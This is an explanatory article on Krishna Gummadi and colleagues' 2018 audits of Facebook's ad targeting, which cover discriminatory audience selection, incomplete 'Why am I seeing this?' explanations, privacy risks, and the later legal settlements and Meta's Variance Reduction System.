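# Krishna Gummadi's Work on Discrimination and Transparency in Online Targeted Advertising

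## How advertisers chose their audiences on Facebook

Online targeted advertising means showing an ad only to users the advertiser has selected, usually by traits that a website has recorded or guessed. Facebook (now Meta) runs one of the largest targeted systems. In 2018, a group of computer scientists in Europe, the United States and Brazil published three studies of it. Krishna Gummadi, of the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems (MPI-SWS) in Germany, co-authored all three.

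*Potential for Discrimination in Online Targeted Advertising* (Speicher, Ali and colleagues, 2018) examined whether advertisers could select people by race or gender. *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media* (Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues) compared what Facebook told users about their ads with what advertisers had chosen. *Privacy Risks with Facebook's PII-based Targeting* (Venkatadri, Andreou and colleagues) examined the risk that the advertising tools might expose facts about individual people. All three papers concern the same advertising system, and they followed a public dispute over what it allowed.

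### Gummadi and his collaborators

Gummadi is a scientific director at MPI-SWS, where he heads the Networked Systems research group, and a professor at Saarland University. MPI-SWS's *Krishna Gummadi's Short Bio* lists widely cited work on peer-to-peer systems, internet access networks, social media and fair machine learning. The advertising studies combine his work on systems and fairness, since they measure a very large system from the outside and then judge how it treats people. In 2017 the European Research Council gave him an Advanced Grant for a project on fairness in "social computing". The project's final report, *Periodic Reporting for period 4* on the EU research portal CORDIS, lists the audits of ad platforms as part of the project, along with work on search rankings and marketplaces such as Amazon.

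Gummadi produced the findings in all three papers with teams of researchers. He is not first author on any of them, and in this field the first author has usually done the largest share of the work. The first authors were Till Speicher of MPI-SWS, Athanasios Andreou of EURECOM in France, and Giridhari Venkatadri of Northeastern University in the United States. Four people co-wrote all three papers: Gummadi, Venkatadri, Alan Mislove of Northeastern, and Patrick Loiseau, who held posts in Grenoble and at MPI-SWS. Oana Goga, also of Grenoble, co-wrote two. Muhammad Ali, second author on the discrimination paper, was writing his master's thesis under Gummadi at the time. Ali (2018) thanks him in *Measuring Bias in Facebook’s Ad-Targeting Attributes* for teaching the importance of "focusing on the foundations of every problem before rushing to solve it".

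In October 2018, after the papers appeared, Facebook awarded Gummadi and Mislove $60,000 for follow-up work to develop advertising statistics with firm privacy guarantees, according to MPI-SWS's *News 2018* (2018).

### From a user's clicks to an ad

Before an ad appeared in someone's feed, Facebook had to infer information about that person, an advertiser had to choose an audience, and an auction had to match the advertiser with the person.

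Facebook had its users' profiles, posts and page likes. It could also follow them to any outside website that carried a Like button, a Facebook login or a tracking pixel (code that reports each visit). And it bought information from data brokers, companies that compile records such as voter rolls, loyalty-card purchases and surveys. Facebook used this data to compute attributes, the traits that advertisers can select on. Each attribute, such as "new parents", either applies to a user or does not.

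Andreou and colleagues collected Facebook's predefined list of attributes for the United States and counted 614 from Facebook's own data and 507 from outside data brokers, about 45% of the total. The brokers supplied information Facebook could not easily work out, such as net worth, credit cards and recent mortgages. Advertisers could also type a word into a search box to find other interests that Facebook had attached to users, such as pizza or space exploration. Speicher and colleagues put the number of these free-form attributes at hundreds of thousands at least. Facebook gave the public only general descriptions of how it decided that a person had a given attribute.

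In the second step, the advertiser defines an audience, sets a bid and chooses a goal, such as reaching as many people as possible or winning purchases. When a user is due to see an ad, Facebook holds an auction among the campaigns competing for that user and picks the winners. The result depends only partly on bids. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated discrimination* explains that platforms also narrow the competition, so that advertisers mostly bid for people who are more likely to click.

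Researchers distinguish targeting from delivery. Targeting is the advertiser's choice of who is eligible to see an ad. *Discrimination through Optimization*, by Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues, defines delivery as the platform's choices about which users see which ads. These choices determine which of the eligible users see the ad. *Targeted Advertising on Social Media*, an October 2017 talk by Speicher, Grigic-Hlaca and colleagues, gives the example of an advertiser who targets 100 men and 100 women. If it costs more to show the ad to one sex than to the other, one group may see it more often, even though the advertiser targeted them equally.

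The three 2018 papers cover inference and targeting. Andreou and colleagues left the auction for future work because its outcome depends on every rival advertiser and every user online at the time. Even if an advertiser chose an audience that was fair by these papers' measures, the ad could still be shown unfairly within that audience.

### Three ways to pick an audience

Take a small shop that sells tennis rackets over the counter and online. Its owner could build an audience on Facebook in three ways.

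An advertiser could describe the people she wanted to reach. The interface let her set a location, an age range, a gender and a language, and then add attributes as alternatives, requirements or exclusions. A racket seller, for example, might ask for people who were interested in tennis or badminton, were parents of teenagers, and were not expats. Facebook then found everyone who fit the description. The advertiser needed no customer data, only an idea of who buys rackets. The exclusions became the centre of the dispute described below.

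The shop owner could also target specific people, such as those in her customer book. Since 2012, Facebook had let advertisers create a "custom audience" by uploading a list of personally identifying information, or PII: email addresses, phone numbers, names with postcodes. Venkatadri and colleagues tested the upload form and found that it accepted 15 types of field. An email address or a phone number was enough to match someone, but a first and last name had to be combined with a city and state, a ZIP code or a date of birth. Facebook scrambled the entries with a one-way code before upload, looked for matching accounts and returned an audience within a few hours. The owner learned roughly how many people had matched but not which accounts were theirs, and she could not advertise to a custom audience of fewer than 20. (Google's minimum for its equivalent was 1,000.) She could also use the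 tracking pixel to create an audience of people who had visited the shop's website.

When an advertiser uploads a custom audience instead of describing one, Facebook receives the list but not the reason anyone is on it. The advertiser might upload all her customers, only those who spent over $200, or only those with a certain kind of surname.

The last option, a look-alike audience, suits a shop that has already advertised to its existing customers and wants to find new ones. The owner provides a source audience, such as her customer list or the fans of her Facebook page, and asks for people like them. Facebook ranks all its users in a chosen country by their similarity to the source, and she takes a slice of the ranking, up to the closest 10%. These audiences are very large. When Speicher and colleagues asked for the closest 2% in the United States, they got about 4.2 million people. Facebook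 selects the audience using a measure of similarity that it doesn't disclose, so the owner picks neither traits nor individuals.

With all three methods, the interface showed an estimate of the audience's size, called the potential reach. At the time of the studies, Facebook defined this as the number of daily active people who matched the advertiser's selections, and it rounded the figure. Advertisers could see the estimate change as they added conditions or excluded groups, before paying for anything. They could use it to plan their ads, and the researchers used it as their main measuring tool.

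### The "ethnic affinity" dispute

The controversy over these tools began with a mistaken inference. In 2015 Surya Mattu, a data journalist at the investigative newsroom ProPublica, worked out how to collect the advertising categories in which Facebook had placed him. Facebook had assigned both him and his colleague Terry Parris Jr. an "ethnic affinity" for African Americans, though neither is Black. Their colleague Julia Angwin recalls in The Markup's *Facebook Quietly Ends Racial Ad Profiling* (2020) that a civil rights lawyer, Rachel Goodman, then called her to point out a worse problem, which was that advertisers could use such categories to break anti-discrimination law.

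In October 2016 the ProPublica reporters Parris and Angwin bought an ad in Facebook's housing categories, aimed it at house hunters, and excluded anyone with an affinity for African-American, Asian-American or Hispanic people. Facebook approved it within 15 minutes. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 makes it illegal to publish an ad for the sale or rental of a home that indicates a preference by race, religion, sex or several other traits. The civil rights lawyer John Relman called what the reporters showed him "massively illegal". ProPublica later added a clarification to *Facebook Lets Advertisers Exclude Users by Race* that the ad was placed in the housing categories but did not itself offer housing, which weakens the example somewhat.

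Facebook's main defence was that affinity is not race. A manager explained that the company did not ask members their race, and assigned affinities from the pages and posts they had engaged with. He added, reasonably, that exclusion had innocent uses, such as keeping Hispanic-affinity users out of an English-language campaign to compare it with a Spanish one. Affinity and race were indeed different, as Mattu and Parris could confirm from their own profiles, but this doesn't answer the complaint, because a category that is wrong about some people can still shut out most members of a group. Gummadi's collaborators set out to measure how closely affinity tracked race.

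Within weeks, Facebook promised to disable ethnic affinity marketing for ads it identified as offering housing, employment or credit (Egan, 2016, *Improving Enforcement and Promoting Diversity*). In February 2017, *Improving Enforcement and Promoting Diversity* (Facebook, 2017) gave the details. Facebook was testing machine learning to recognise such ads. It would reject them if they included or excluded an affinity segment. If they used any other segment, the advertiser would have to certify that the ad complied with the law.

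In November 2017 ProPublica tested Facebook again. Its reporters bought dozens of ads for a rental flat that did not exist, this time excluding a much wider range of people, including African Americans, Jews, Spanish speakers, mothers of high-school children and people interested in wheelchair ramps. Facebook approved every ad, nearly all of them within three minutes. The slowest approval, for an ad that excluded people interested in Islam, took 22 minutes. The reporters never saw a certification screen. The only change ProPublica could see in the ad-buying system was that Facebook had renamed "ethnic affinity" to "multicultural affinity" and moved it from the "Demographics" menu to "Behaviors".

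Facebook blamed a "technical failure", which may well explain most of these ads, since a filter that does not detect a rental ad will not stop it. But one of ProPublica's test ads used no affinity category and instead targeted ZIP codes in Brooklyn where more than half the residents were non-Hispanic white people. Even if the February system had worked as designed, Facebook would have shown that advertiser a form to tick rather than automatically rejecting the ad.

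Facebook soon added more restrictions. On 29 November, it said it would temporarily stop advertisers from excluding racial groups while it studied the problem, according to Fortune's *Facebook Suspends Ad Targeting That Allows for Discrimination* (2017). Facebook's notice to developers, *Removed Exclusion Targeting of Multicultural Affinity Segments for Ads* (2017), dates the removal to 1 December and adds that the company had since blocked exclusions in other sensitive areas. Each of these remedies removed options that advertisers could select. When the researchers' papers came out a few months later, it was still unclear whether that could be enough.

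### Auditing from the advertiser's side

ProPublica's staff had thought hard about buying fake ads, which went against the newsroom's usual rule on impersonation. They concluded, in ProPublica's *Why We Had to Buy Racist, Sexist, Xenophobic, Ableist and Otherwise Awful*, that there was no other way to test the system. The academics were in much the same position. They had no access to Facebook's code or internal data, but they could get an advertiser's account. Venkatadri and colleagues noted in slides for the US Federal Trade Commission that "anyone can be an advertiser".

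In 2011 the computer scientist Aleksandra Korolova showed that an advertiser could combine attributes until only one Facebook user matched them all, then use the audience statistics to learn information that user had set to private. Facebook responded by setting a minimum audience size. The 2018 studies used the same idea with newer tools. Andreou and colleagues opened test accounts in ten countries to see which attributes Facebook offered in each. For two of the papers, the researchers did not need to show anyone an ad. They defined an audience, read its estimated size, changed the definition and read the size again, and in the discrimination study they automated these queries. The study of explanations required real ads, and the researchers bid well above Facebook's suggested price so that the ads would reach volunteers who had agreed to record what they saw. All three teams also used North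 Carolina's public voter rolls, which provided long lists of real names and, for the discrimination study, each voter's race.

An audit of this kind can show what advertisers are able to do but not how many of them do it, and it relies on Facebook's own estimates of audience size. The interface also kept changing, so the measurements describe the system roughly as it stood in 2017.

In the October 2017 talk, the group sorted its concerns into transparency, control, fairness and privacy. *Lecture 11* of a course at MPI-SWS, Gummadi's institute, later matched the three papers to transparency, fairness and privacy. On fairness, Speicher and colleagues asked how many ways an advertiser could include or exclude people by traits such as race, whether out of malice or ignorance, once the obvious category was off limits. On transparency, Andreou and colleagues asked how fully and accurately Facebook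 answered "Why am I seeing this?" and listed what it had inferred about each user. On privacy, Venkatadri and colleagues asked whether someone with only an advertiser's account could use the audience sizes to learn private facts about a particular person.

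## Discrimination judged by who is selected

Facebook's first remedies all changed the targeting options available to advertisers. Speicher and colleagues proposed checking which people an advertiser selects, whichever tool the advertiser uses, rather than which options are available.

### Intent, process and outcome

Intent is a poor test of discrimination because outsiders can't observe whether a landlord meant to keep Black tenants away, and a careless landlord shuts out the same people as a malicious one. Facebook had looked at process instead, treating a housing ad as suspect if it used a restricted attribute. That rule works only if someone has thought of every route to the same audience, and it can't catch a custom audience, which need not use any attributes.

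Judging the outcome avoids both difficulties but needs a yardstick, and Speicher and colleagues adapted one from the law on hiring. An employer picks from a pool of applicants. An advertiser picks from the relevant audience, meaning all the users who might find the ad useful. For any sensitive attribute, such as being Black, the calculation has two steps:

- Representation ratio = the share of relevant users in the group whom the advertiser selects, divided by the share of relevant users outside the group whom she selects.
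- Disparity = that ratio or its inverse, whichever is larger.

Suppose 1,000 users might want a flat, and 200 of them are Black. The landlord's audience includes 20 of those 200 (10%) and 400 of the other 800 (50%). The representation ratio is 0.2, so the disparity is 5. Among these 1,000 users, those who aren't Black are five times as likely as Black users to be eligible to see the ad.

The researchers suggested treating anything above 1.25 as discriminatory. This threshold comes from the "80% rule", a rough test for disparate impact, the legal term for a neutral-looking practice that disadvantages one group more than others. Under the rule, a selection rate below 80% of another group's rate is a warning sign, and 1 divided by 0.8 is 1.25. If our landlord selects half of non-Black users, she can select anywhere from 40% to 62.5% of Black users without exceeding the threshold.

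They also measured recall, the share of a group that a selection includes. An attribute can sort people by race almost perfectly and still apply to very few people.

### Tests with North Carolina's voter rolls

The researchers needed people whose race they knew for these calculations, so they used North Carolina's voter rolls, where voters state their own race. From 7.5 million records, they drew 10,000 voters at random for each of several races, both sexes and three age bands, and uploaded each list as a custom audience. Facebook could reach between 5,700 and 7,100 people from each list. The researchers then narrowed each audience to users with Facebook's matching label and recorded its size again.

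Black voters make up 22.4% of the rolls. Of the reachable users on the Black list, 82.5% had the African American affinity label. On the Hispanic list, 50.8% of reachable users had the matching label, and on the Asian list only 28.8% did.

The Asian figure may reflect the limits of Facebook's label more than a failure to target Asian people. Everyone on that list had registered as Asian, so unless Facebook had matched many records to the wrong accounts, an ad sent to the list would have reached mostly Asian people, however Facebook labeled them. Speicher and colleagues suspected that Facebook didn't know many users' race, but left the question open.

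An advertiser could do much the same elsewhere. Eight states included race in their voter files at the time. For other states, companies such as Catalist inferred race from names and addresses, and their race data matched voters' own answers 91% of the time. More than 40 states put criminal records online, so an advertiser could build a list of people with convictions.

The same one-race lists gave the team a way to test attributes. They took each of Facebook's 1,100 or so predefined attributes in turn and measured what share of each list had it. These were the strongest results for Black users, leaving out attributes that applied to under 5% of the population:

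| Attribute | Representation ratio | Disparity |
|---|---|---|
| African American affinity | 7.06 | 7.1 |
| US politics: very liberal | 6.44 | 6.4 |
| Interest: online games | 4.91 | 4.9 |
| Interest: mountain biking | 0.35 | 2.9 |
| US politics: conservative | 0.22 | 4.5 |
| US politics: very conservative | 0.18 | 5.6 |

Facebook's restriction covered the attribute in the first row, but an advertiser who wanted to avoid Black users could still target people who were "very conservative". For Asian users, the affinity label for their own group wasn't among the top three attributes, and "liberal" (2.76) and "frequent travelers" (2.70) distinguished them better. None of these attributes came close to full coverage. For Black users, recall was 12% for "very liberal" and 17% for the affinity label, so an advertiser who relied on either alone would miss most of them. That matters less to an advertiser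 who only wants an audience with few people of another race.

Advertisers could also find free-form interests by typing. The team began with about 3,000 interests that matched the names of news outlets and followed Facebook's suggestions for related interests until they had nearly 240,000. Of the people interested in BlackNews.com, 89% had African American affinity, compared with 16% of US users. Of those interested in the magazine *Hoa hoc Tro*, 95% had Asian American affinity, compared with 3.4% of US users.

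An advertiser didn't need to know these titles in advance. An advertiser who started from "Fox", with a 37% conservative audience, and kept accepting more conservative suggestions could reach "The Sean Hannity Show", at 95%, in six steps. The suggestions could also disguise whom an advertiser was targeting. For a gay travel site, Facebook suggested the actor Matt Dallas. A reviewer could infer little from his name, but men interested in men were 51 times as common in his audience as among US users generally.

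Look-alike audiences turned a small biased list into a much larger biased audience. From each list of 10,000 voters, Facebook built five bands of about 4.2 million people each, from the closest 2% of the US population out to the 8–10% range. African American affinity was 5.52 times as common in the Black source list as in the country at large. It was still 5.24 times as common in the closest band and 5.06 times as common in the next. Of the 20 bands built from one-race lists, all but the closest 2% for white voters had a disparity above 1.25 in favour of the source group. The advertiser supplies the biased list, but Facebook selects the audience, and Speicher and colleagues suggested that this might make the company more accountable for the result.

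### How far the findings reach

The measure depends on the relevant audience, which the researchers did not measure but assumed to have the same racial make-up as the population. As they point out, the relevant audience can differ from the population, and an ad for men's clothes can reasonably go mostly to men. Housing ads are harder to judge. The people who can afford an expensive flat are not a racial cross-section of the country, so a landlord who selected fairly among them could still fail a test against the whole population. But if she may define the relevant audience herself, she can choose a definition that makes the disparity disappear. A difference between the relevant audience and the population might explain a disparity of 1.4, but a disparity of 6 is hard to explain this way.

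Affinity is also not the same as race, as the earlier dispute had shown. This affects the free-form and look-alike results most, because their percentages are based on Facebook's labels. The table above is more reliable because its racial lists used the race that voters themselves declared.

The study also could not show how common such abuse was. Outsiders can't easily find out for housing and job ads, because Facebook publishes targeting data only for political ads. Sapiezynski, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) used that data in *On the Use of Proxies in Political Ad Targeting* to examine 22,479 accounts that ran political ads in the month before the 2022 US midterm elections. They found that advertisers had spent millions of dollars on ads that included or excluded people by interests with a strong partisan or racial skew. An interest in the musician Ted Nugent, for instance, applied to 12.3%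 of the Republicans they tested and 5.2% of the Democrats. This is weak evidence about landlords, because campaigns have unusual reasons to sort voters, but it does show that advertisers look for substitutes once a platform removes the option to target a group directly.

### Removing options, and then inputs

The paper appeared in February 2018. In March, the National Fair Housing Alliance and other groups sued Facebook. The company removed thousands of categories from its exclusion tool in April and 5,000 targeting options in August. In their history of these changes, Sapiezynski and colleagues attribute them largely to legal challenges, along with pressure from the press. The paper had called this kind of remedy insufficient.

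The lawsuit ended in March 2019 with a settlement that went further. For housing, job and credit ads in the US, Facebook agreed to stop letting advertisers select people by age, gender or ZIP code, and to block attributes that described or appeared to relate to protected groups. It also agreed that, for these ads, its look-alike audience tool would not consider age, gender, relationship status, religious views, school, political views, ZIP code or the sex a user was interested in. Facebook called the new version Special Ad Audiences.

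The change tested the popular idea that an algorithm can't discriminate by a trait that isn't in its input. In *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019) built both kinds of audience from the same deliberately skewed lists. When the source list was all women, women made up 96.1% of the people reached by an ad to the ordinary look-alike audience and 91.2% of those reached by the same ad to the Special Ad Audience.

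Facebook doesn't report race, so the researchers checked how many members of two large lists, one of Black voters and one of white voters, appeared in each new audience. From a Black source list, the look-alike audience contained 61.0% of the Black voters and 16.0% of the white ones. Its replacement, the Special Ad Audience, contained 62.3% and 12.3%, a slightly larger skew. Over 20 repeats with fresh samples, however, the Special Ad Audience was usually slightly less skewed than the look-alike audience. Most people in these audiences were on neither list, so the racial result is suggestive and much less firm than the gender result.

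Sapiezynski and colleagues explained that the remaining data still carried information about gender, because enough facts that correlate with gender will stand in for it. They did not accuse Facebook of breaking the settlement. In August 2019, the US housing department had proposed a rule under which a company could defeat a disparate-impact claim about its model by showing, among other things, that the inputs were not close substitutes for protected traits. Sapiezynski and colleagues used Special Ad Audiences to show the department how little such a check on inputs can guarantee.

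### Skew after the advertiser has chosen

Even when an advertiser selects a perfectly balanced audience, Facebook decides who in it sees the ad. Ali and colleagues measured that step in 2019. Gummadi was not involved in the study, but two of its authors, Ali and Mislove, had worked on the discrimination paper. The researchers spent over $8,500 on real ads. Of the things an advertiser controls, they varied only the ad itself and kept the audience, budget, bidding strategy and timing the same.

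To detect race, they uploaded lists of white voters from one set of North Carolina media markets and Black voters from another. Facebook reports ad delivery by region, so they could infer a recipient's race from the region. They couldn't classify the deliveries outside these markets, which were about a tenth of the total.

The researchers advertised 11 kinds of job, each with five pictures. In the most extreme cases, ads for lumber jobs reached an audience 72% white and 90% male, ads for supermarket cashiers reached an audience 85% female, and ads for taxi companies reached an audience 75% Black. They ran each housing ad twice, swapping the regions assigned to each race, so that regional differences in taste wouldn't be mistaken for racial ones. The audience was over 72% Black for some housing ads and 51% for others.

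Competition from other advertisers can't explain the differences between these ads, because they all faced the same competition. In one experiment, the researchers made pictures 98% transparent, so people saw a white square, but the image data remained in the file. Ads with invisible "masculine" pictures still went to more men than ads with invisible "feminine" ones. Users could hardly have reacted to pictures they couldn't see, so Facebook's software was probably classifying the images and predicting who would be interested.

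Budget alone also changed who saw an ad. When the same ad was targeted at the same audience, men made up over 55% of the people it reached at the smallest budgets and under 45% at the largest, apparently because women cost more to reach.

These results describe the team's own ads, not lumber or housing ads in general. They do show why the 2019 settlement couldn't be enough, since limits on targeting don't control how the platform delivers ads. Broader audiences may even give the delivery system more scope to choose who sees an ad. The findings also undercut Facebook's defence in court that advertisers were "wholly responsible for deciding where, how, and when to publish their ads". That defence mattered because US law largely shields platforms from liability for what others publish.

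### The Variance Reduction System

In June 2022 the Justice Department settled with Meta in its first case against algorithmic discrimination under the Fair Housing Act. Its complaint alleged that Meta's algorithms relied partly on protected traits to determine who received housing ads. According to the Justice Department's page on *United States v. Meta Platforms*, Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the most the law then allowed. It also agreed to stop using Special Ad Audiences for housing ads and to build a system to correct ad delivery. Peter Romer-Friedman, a civil rights lawyer who had brought several cases against the company, told ProPublica that the obstacle had never been feasibility and that it was "a question of will."

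Meta launched the Variance Reduction System for US housing ads in January 2023. In *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts*, Roy Austin (2023), then Meta's vice president of civil rights, wrote that the company extended the system to job and credit ads that October, which the settlement did not require.

The system measures outcomes, as the 2018 paper recommended, but uses a different formula. For the users eligible to see an ad, it calculates what share of all the ads they saw in the past 30 days went to each group. Once the new ad is running, the system compares the ad's own shares with this baseline. The variance is half the sum of the absolute differences. If men and women each account for 50% of the baseline, and the ad goes 40% to men and 60% to women, the variance is 10%. Meta's software then raises or lowers bids to reduce the variance. The system takes gender from users' profiles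 and estimates race from surname and ZIP code.

For housing ads shown at least 1,000 times, the settlement required a variance of 10% or less in 91.7% of ads for gender and 81.0% for race. It also required a variance of 5% or less for race in 61.0% of these ads. The 10% limit allows large relative differences, especially for small groups. If Black users make up 12% of the baseline but receive 2% of an ad's impressions, with the difference going to white users, the variance is 10%, which is within the limit. The 2018 formula gives a disparity of about 6.7 for the same figures.

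An outside firm, Guidehouse, checked compliance using totals that Meta supplied. It had no disaggregated data, so it created a synthetic dataset to supplement its analysis. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) published the first test independent of Meta in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*. They ran 36 pairs of identical ads for things like golf, hair products and university courses, and declared one ad in each pair as housing to switch the system on.

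Racial variance was above 10% without the system in all 18 pairs that measured race. With the system, it fell below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. The researchers couldn't see Meta's baseline, so they estimated it from the average of the corrected ads, which makes those ads' variance look somewhat lower. But the effect also appears in the raw shares. A hair-product ad went to an audience that was 60–65% Black without the system and 43–44% Black with it.

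On average, ads under the system reached 9.82% fewer people and cost 12.02% more per thousand people reached. In four of six comparisons for the hair-product ad, both groups saw it less, so the system narrowed the gap without giving either group more access. When the researchers declared that ad as employment or credit, 55–60% of its audience was Black, close to the share without the system. Meta's voluntary extension of the system to those categories seems to have done little, at least for this one ad.

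Imana and colleagues also found gaps in the settlement's terms. The settlement counts how often an ad is shown rather than how many people see it, so an ad shown once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as equally delivered to men and women. It also gives every ad the same weight, whatever its size. Using political ads as a proxy, they calculated that Meta could exempt the largest 19% of ads, meet the 81% target for race, and leave 78.9% of all showings uncorrected. They had no evidence that Meta did this.

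The settlement put Meta under court oversight through 27 June 2026, according to the Justice Department. The targeting restrictions were still in place in May 2026, when Meta updated *Special Ad Categories*, its rules for developers. Advertisers of housing, jobs and financial products could not choose an age range (with an exception for some credit ads in Europe), a gender, a ZIP code or a look-alike audience. They could not exclude any interests and could include only those on an approved list.

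Advertisers could still upload customer lists if Meta's system marked them as eligible. Imana and colleagues had used lists of voters, chosen by race from voter rolls, for ads they declared as housing ads. Their lists were balanced, so the experiment doesn't show whether Meta would accept a list of 10,000 white voters. If it did, the Variance Reduction System would have little to correct, because its baseline is the audience the advertiser selected.

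## What Facebook's ad explanations left out

A researcher with an advertiser's account could see how Facebook sorted people into audiences, but the people themselves knew only what Facebook told them. Since 2014, Facebook had offered a "Why am I seeing this?" button for each ad, and an Ad Preferences page listed attributes that the company had inferred about the user. Andreou and colleagues call the text behind the button an ad explanation, which concerns the advertiser's choice of audience, and the contents of the page a data explanation. Neither covered the auction that matched a user with an ad.

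The team defined properties of explanations that they could test, rather than trying to define a good explanation, because what makes an explanation good depends on who wants it. A curious user may be happy with one reason, but a regulator checking for discrimination would need every attribute the advertiser used.

### What counts as a full and honest answer

In an example from a talk by Andreou and colleagues, an advertiser targets people interested in both koalas and kangaroos. The ad reaches a user who likes koalas, kangaroos and wallabies.

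- A complete explanation lists both koalas and kangaroos.
- A correct explanation lists nothing the advertiser didn't choose. If Facebook tells the user that the advertiser wanted wallaby fans, the explanation is incorrect. If Facebook tells her only that this *may* be so, the researchers call the explanation misleading.
- A personalized explanation depends on the user's own attributes. If the advertiser had asked for fans of koalas or kangaroos, someone who likes only koalas would read only about koalas.
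- Explanations are consistent if two users who match the same attributes get the same one.
- They are deterministic if a user gets the same explanation for every ad with the same targeting.

An incomplete explanation can still be useful, since a long list of reasons may overwhelm people. But a platform that gives only one reason has to choose which one. If 90% of users have one attribute and 1% have another, a user learns much more about why she saw the ad from the rarer attribute.

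### Holiday ads for 35 volunteers

The team wrote a Chrome extension that recorded the ads a volunteer saw on Facebook, along with Facebook's explanations for them. They recruited 35 colleagues and relatives and collected 26,173 ads. The researchers knew what Facebook had told the user but not what targeting the advertiser had chosen. So they also bought ads suggesting holidays in Saarbrücken or Nice and tried to reach the volunteers with them. They targeted the city where most of the volunteers lived, or mixed the volunteers' details into lists of hundreds or thousands of strangers. Of 135 campaigns, 96 reached at least one volunteer. In total, 14 volunteers received these ads, which produced 254 explanations.

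Most explanations had two parts. The first stated one reason as fact, such as an interest in electronic music. The second began "There may be other reasons" and listed an age range, a gender and a location that the advertiser might have chosen.

The first part never contained more than one attribute, even though the researchers had required two attributes in 51 of their campaigns and three in 28. Every recipient had all the required attributes.

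The order in which the researchers entered the attributes made no difference. When two attributes were of the same type, Facebook showed the more common one in all 52 explanations the researchers collected. For an ad aimed at people interested in video games (915 million users) and photography (659 million), it mentioned only video games. When the types differed, Facebook showed demographic attributes ahead of interests, interests ahead of uploaded lists, and uploaded lists ahead of behaviours. Parts of this ranking rest on very few tests. The researchers compared a single interest with an uploaded list in 26 campaigns, but behaviours with a list in only four.

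None of the 26,173 explanations mentioned exclusions, and neither did those for three campaigns in which the researchers excluded people with a particular attribute.

An advertiser who knew these rules could hide a sensitive attribute by adding a common one. Facebook's affinity labels counted as behaviours, the type ranked last. If the ranking held, an advertiser could target people with African American affinity who were also interested in video games, and Facebook's explanation would mention only the video games. A landlord who excluded people by affinity, while Facebook still allowed it, did not need to add another attribute to hide the exclusion.

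The trick also worked for uploaded lists. In one test, the researchers targeted a list of volunteers' email addresses and added interests in photography and Facebook. *Facebook's 'transparency' efforts hide key reasons for showing ads* (Goga, 2019) reports that recipients learned only that they were interested in Facebook, an interest they shared with 1.3 billion other people.

Some explanations also included reasons the advertiser had never chosen. The researchers set no location in 65 campaigns, yet every explanation listed the user's current location as a possible reason. By the team's definition this is misleading rather than incorrect, because Facebook only said "may". Andreou and colleagues didn't think it was deliberate and suspected that Facebook filled in the user's location automatically when the advertiser left the location blank.

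Facebook did better on the other tests. Its explanations were personalized, and the team found no evidence that they were inconsistent. They were not always deterministic, since 3% of the ads that a user saw more than once came with different explanations. In over half of those cases, the only change was a different location in the second part of the explanation.

### What Facebook had inferred

Andreou and colleagues judged data explanations by similar standards. A specific explanation identifies the actions that led to an inference, so the user can avoid them. A complete one includes every attribute advertisers can use, now and over time. A correct one lists only actions that led to the inference.

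The Ad Preferences page listed between 4 and 893 attributes per volunteer, with a median of 153. Facebook gave reasons only for interests, and 97% of the 9,929 reasons the team collected were vague. Typically, Facebook said that the user had liked a page "related to" the interest but didn't name the page. On average, 4.3% of a user's attributes changed each day, but Ad Preferences kept no history, so someone who checked it once a month would miss most of the attributes that had come and gone.

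The team only briefly tested whether the reasons Facebook gave were correct. They created a fake account, liked 22 pages about US politics and television, and watched Facebook infer 27 interests. They found no errors in the reasons, though reasons this general are hard to prove wrong.

The largest gap concerned data brokers. Their attributes made up 45% of the predefined ones in the United States, but none appeared on any volunteer's page. A Facebook representative had said the company deliberately left them out because it had not collected the data itself. Ad explanations gave little more detail. An advertiser could select people with liquid assets of $1 to $24,999, for example, but when the researchers targeted attributes from the broker Acxiom, Facebook told users only that the audience was "based on data provided by Acxiom", without saying what the data was.

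### How much a small sample can prove

The study's 35 volunteers were colleagues and relatives, not a representative sample of Facebook's users. Andreou and colleagues reply that the number of volunteers affects only the chance of collecting an explanation, and that a single counterexample is enough to refute a property. This is a good answer on completeness, because even one omitted attribute shows that Facebook's explanations weren't always complete, and the team saw omissions in dozens of campaigns. It doesn't help with the rules for how Facebook chose which attribute to show. Those rules generalize from a limited set of cases, so the team wrote that its results suggested them but did not prove them. The sample also couldn't show how many advertisers were hiding anything.

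In Facebook's response to Quartz, product manager Matt Hural said that people had consistently told the company they preferred "a few reasons". Facebook added that its ad review was meant to catch malicious advertisers before their ads ran, and that the company was working to fix the location problem. It defended the word "may" by saying that its own algorithms, as well as the advertiser's choices, affected who saw an ad.

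The last point is fair, since the study did not examine the auction. The other points are weaker. People may well prefer short explanations, but that doesn't justify showing them the most common attribute. Facebook's reviewers had also approved ProPublica's discriminatory housing ads within minutes.

The team also released AdAnalyst, a free browser extension that showed users statistics about the advertisers targeting them and about other people who had received the same ads. Between March 2017 and August 2018, more than 600 people used it to share 235,000 ads from over 50,000 advertisers. *Measuring the Facebook Advertising Ecosystem* (Andreou, Silva and colleagues, 2019), which Gummadi did not co-author, examined how real advertisers were using the platform.

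Goga reports that 16% of the advertisers used look-alike audiences, 2% used uploaded personal information and 2% used data-broker attributes. The true shares may be higher, because the researchers couldn't see other advertisers' settings and Facebook's explanations showed only one attribute. Goga also says the search box could lead advertisers towards vulnerable people. Someone who typed "alcoholic" got suggestions including people interested in Alcoholics Anonymous and a group called "adult children of alcoholics".

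### From broker data to machine learning

On 28 March 2018, a month after Andreou and colleagues presented their paper, Facebook announced that it would end Partner Categories, its name for broker attributes. It planned to remove them over six months in the United States and six other countries, according to CBN's *Facebook Ending Ad Targeting Using Outside Data* (2018). The study was probably not the main cause. Facebook was in the middle of the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political data firm that had obtained information on up to 87 million users, and Axios' *Facebook shutting down third-party ad targeting tool* (2018) linked the decision to the turmoil over Facebook's data policies. Because Facebook withdrew the attributes, it never had to explain them.

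Facebook then revised the explanations themselves. In *A Year Under the DSA*, Benzaamia, El fraihi and colleagues (2026) traced the changes through 38,011 Facebook explanations that volunteers in Germany received between September 2017 and March 2025. After a revision in 2019, explanations could include a user's employer or education, the videos they had watched and their use of an advertiser's app. The revised explanations gave more kinds of reasons but were often less clear about where the data came from.

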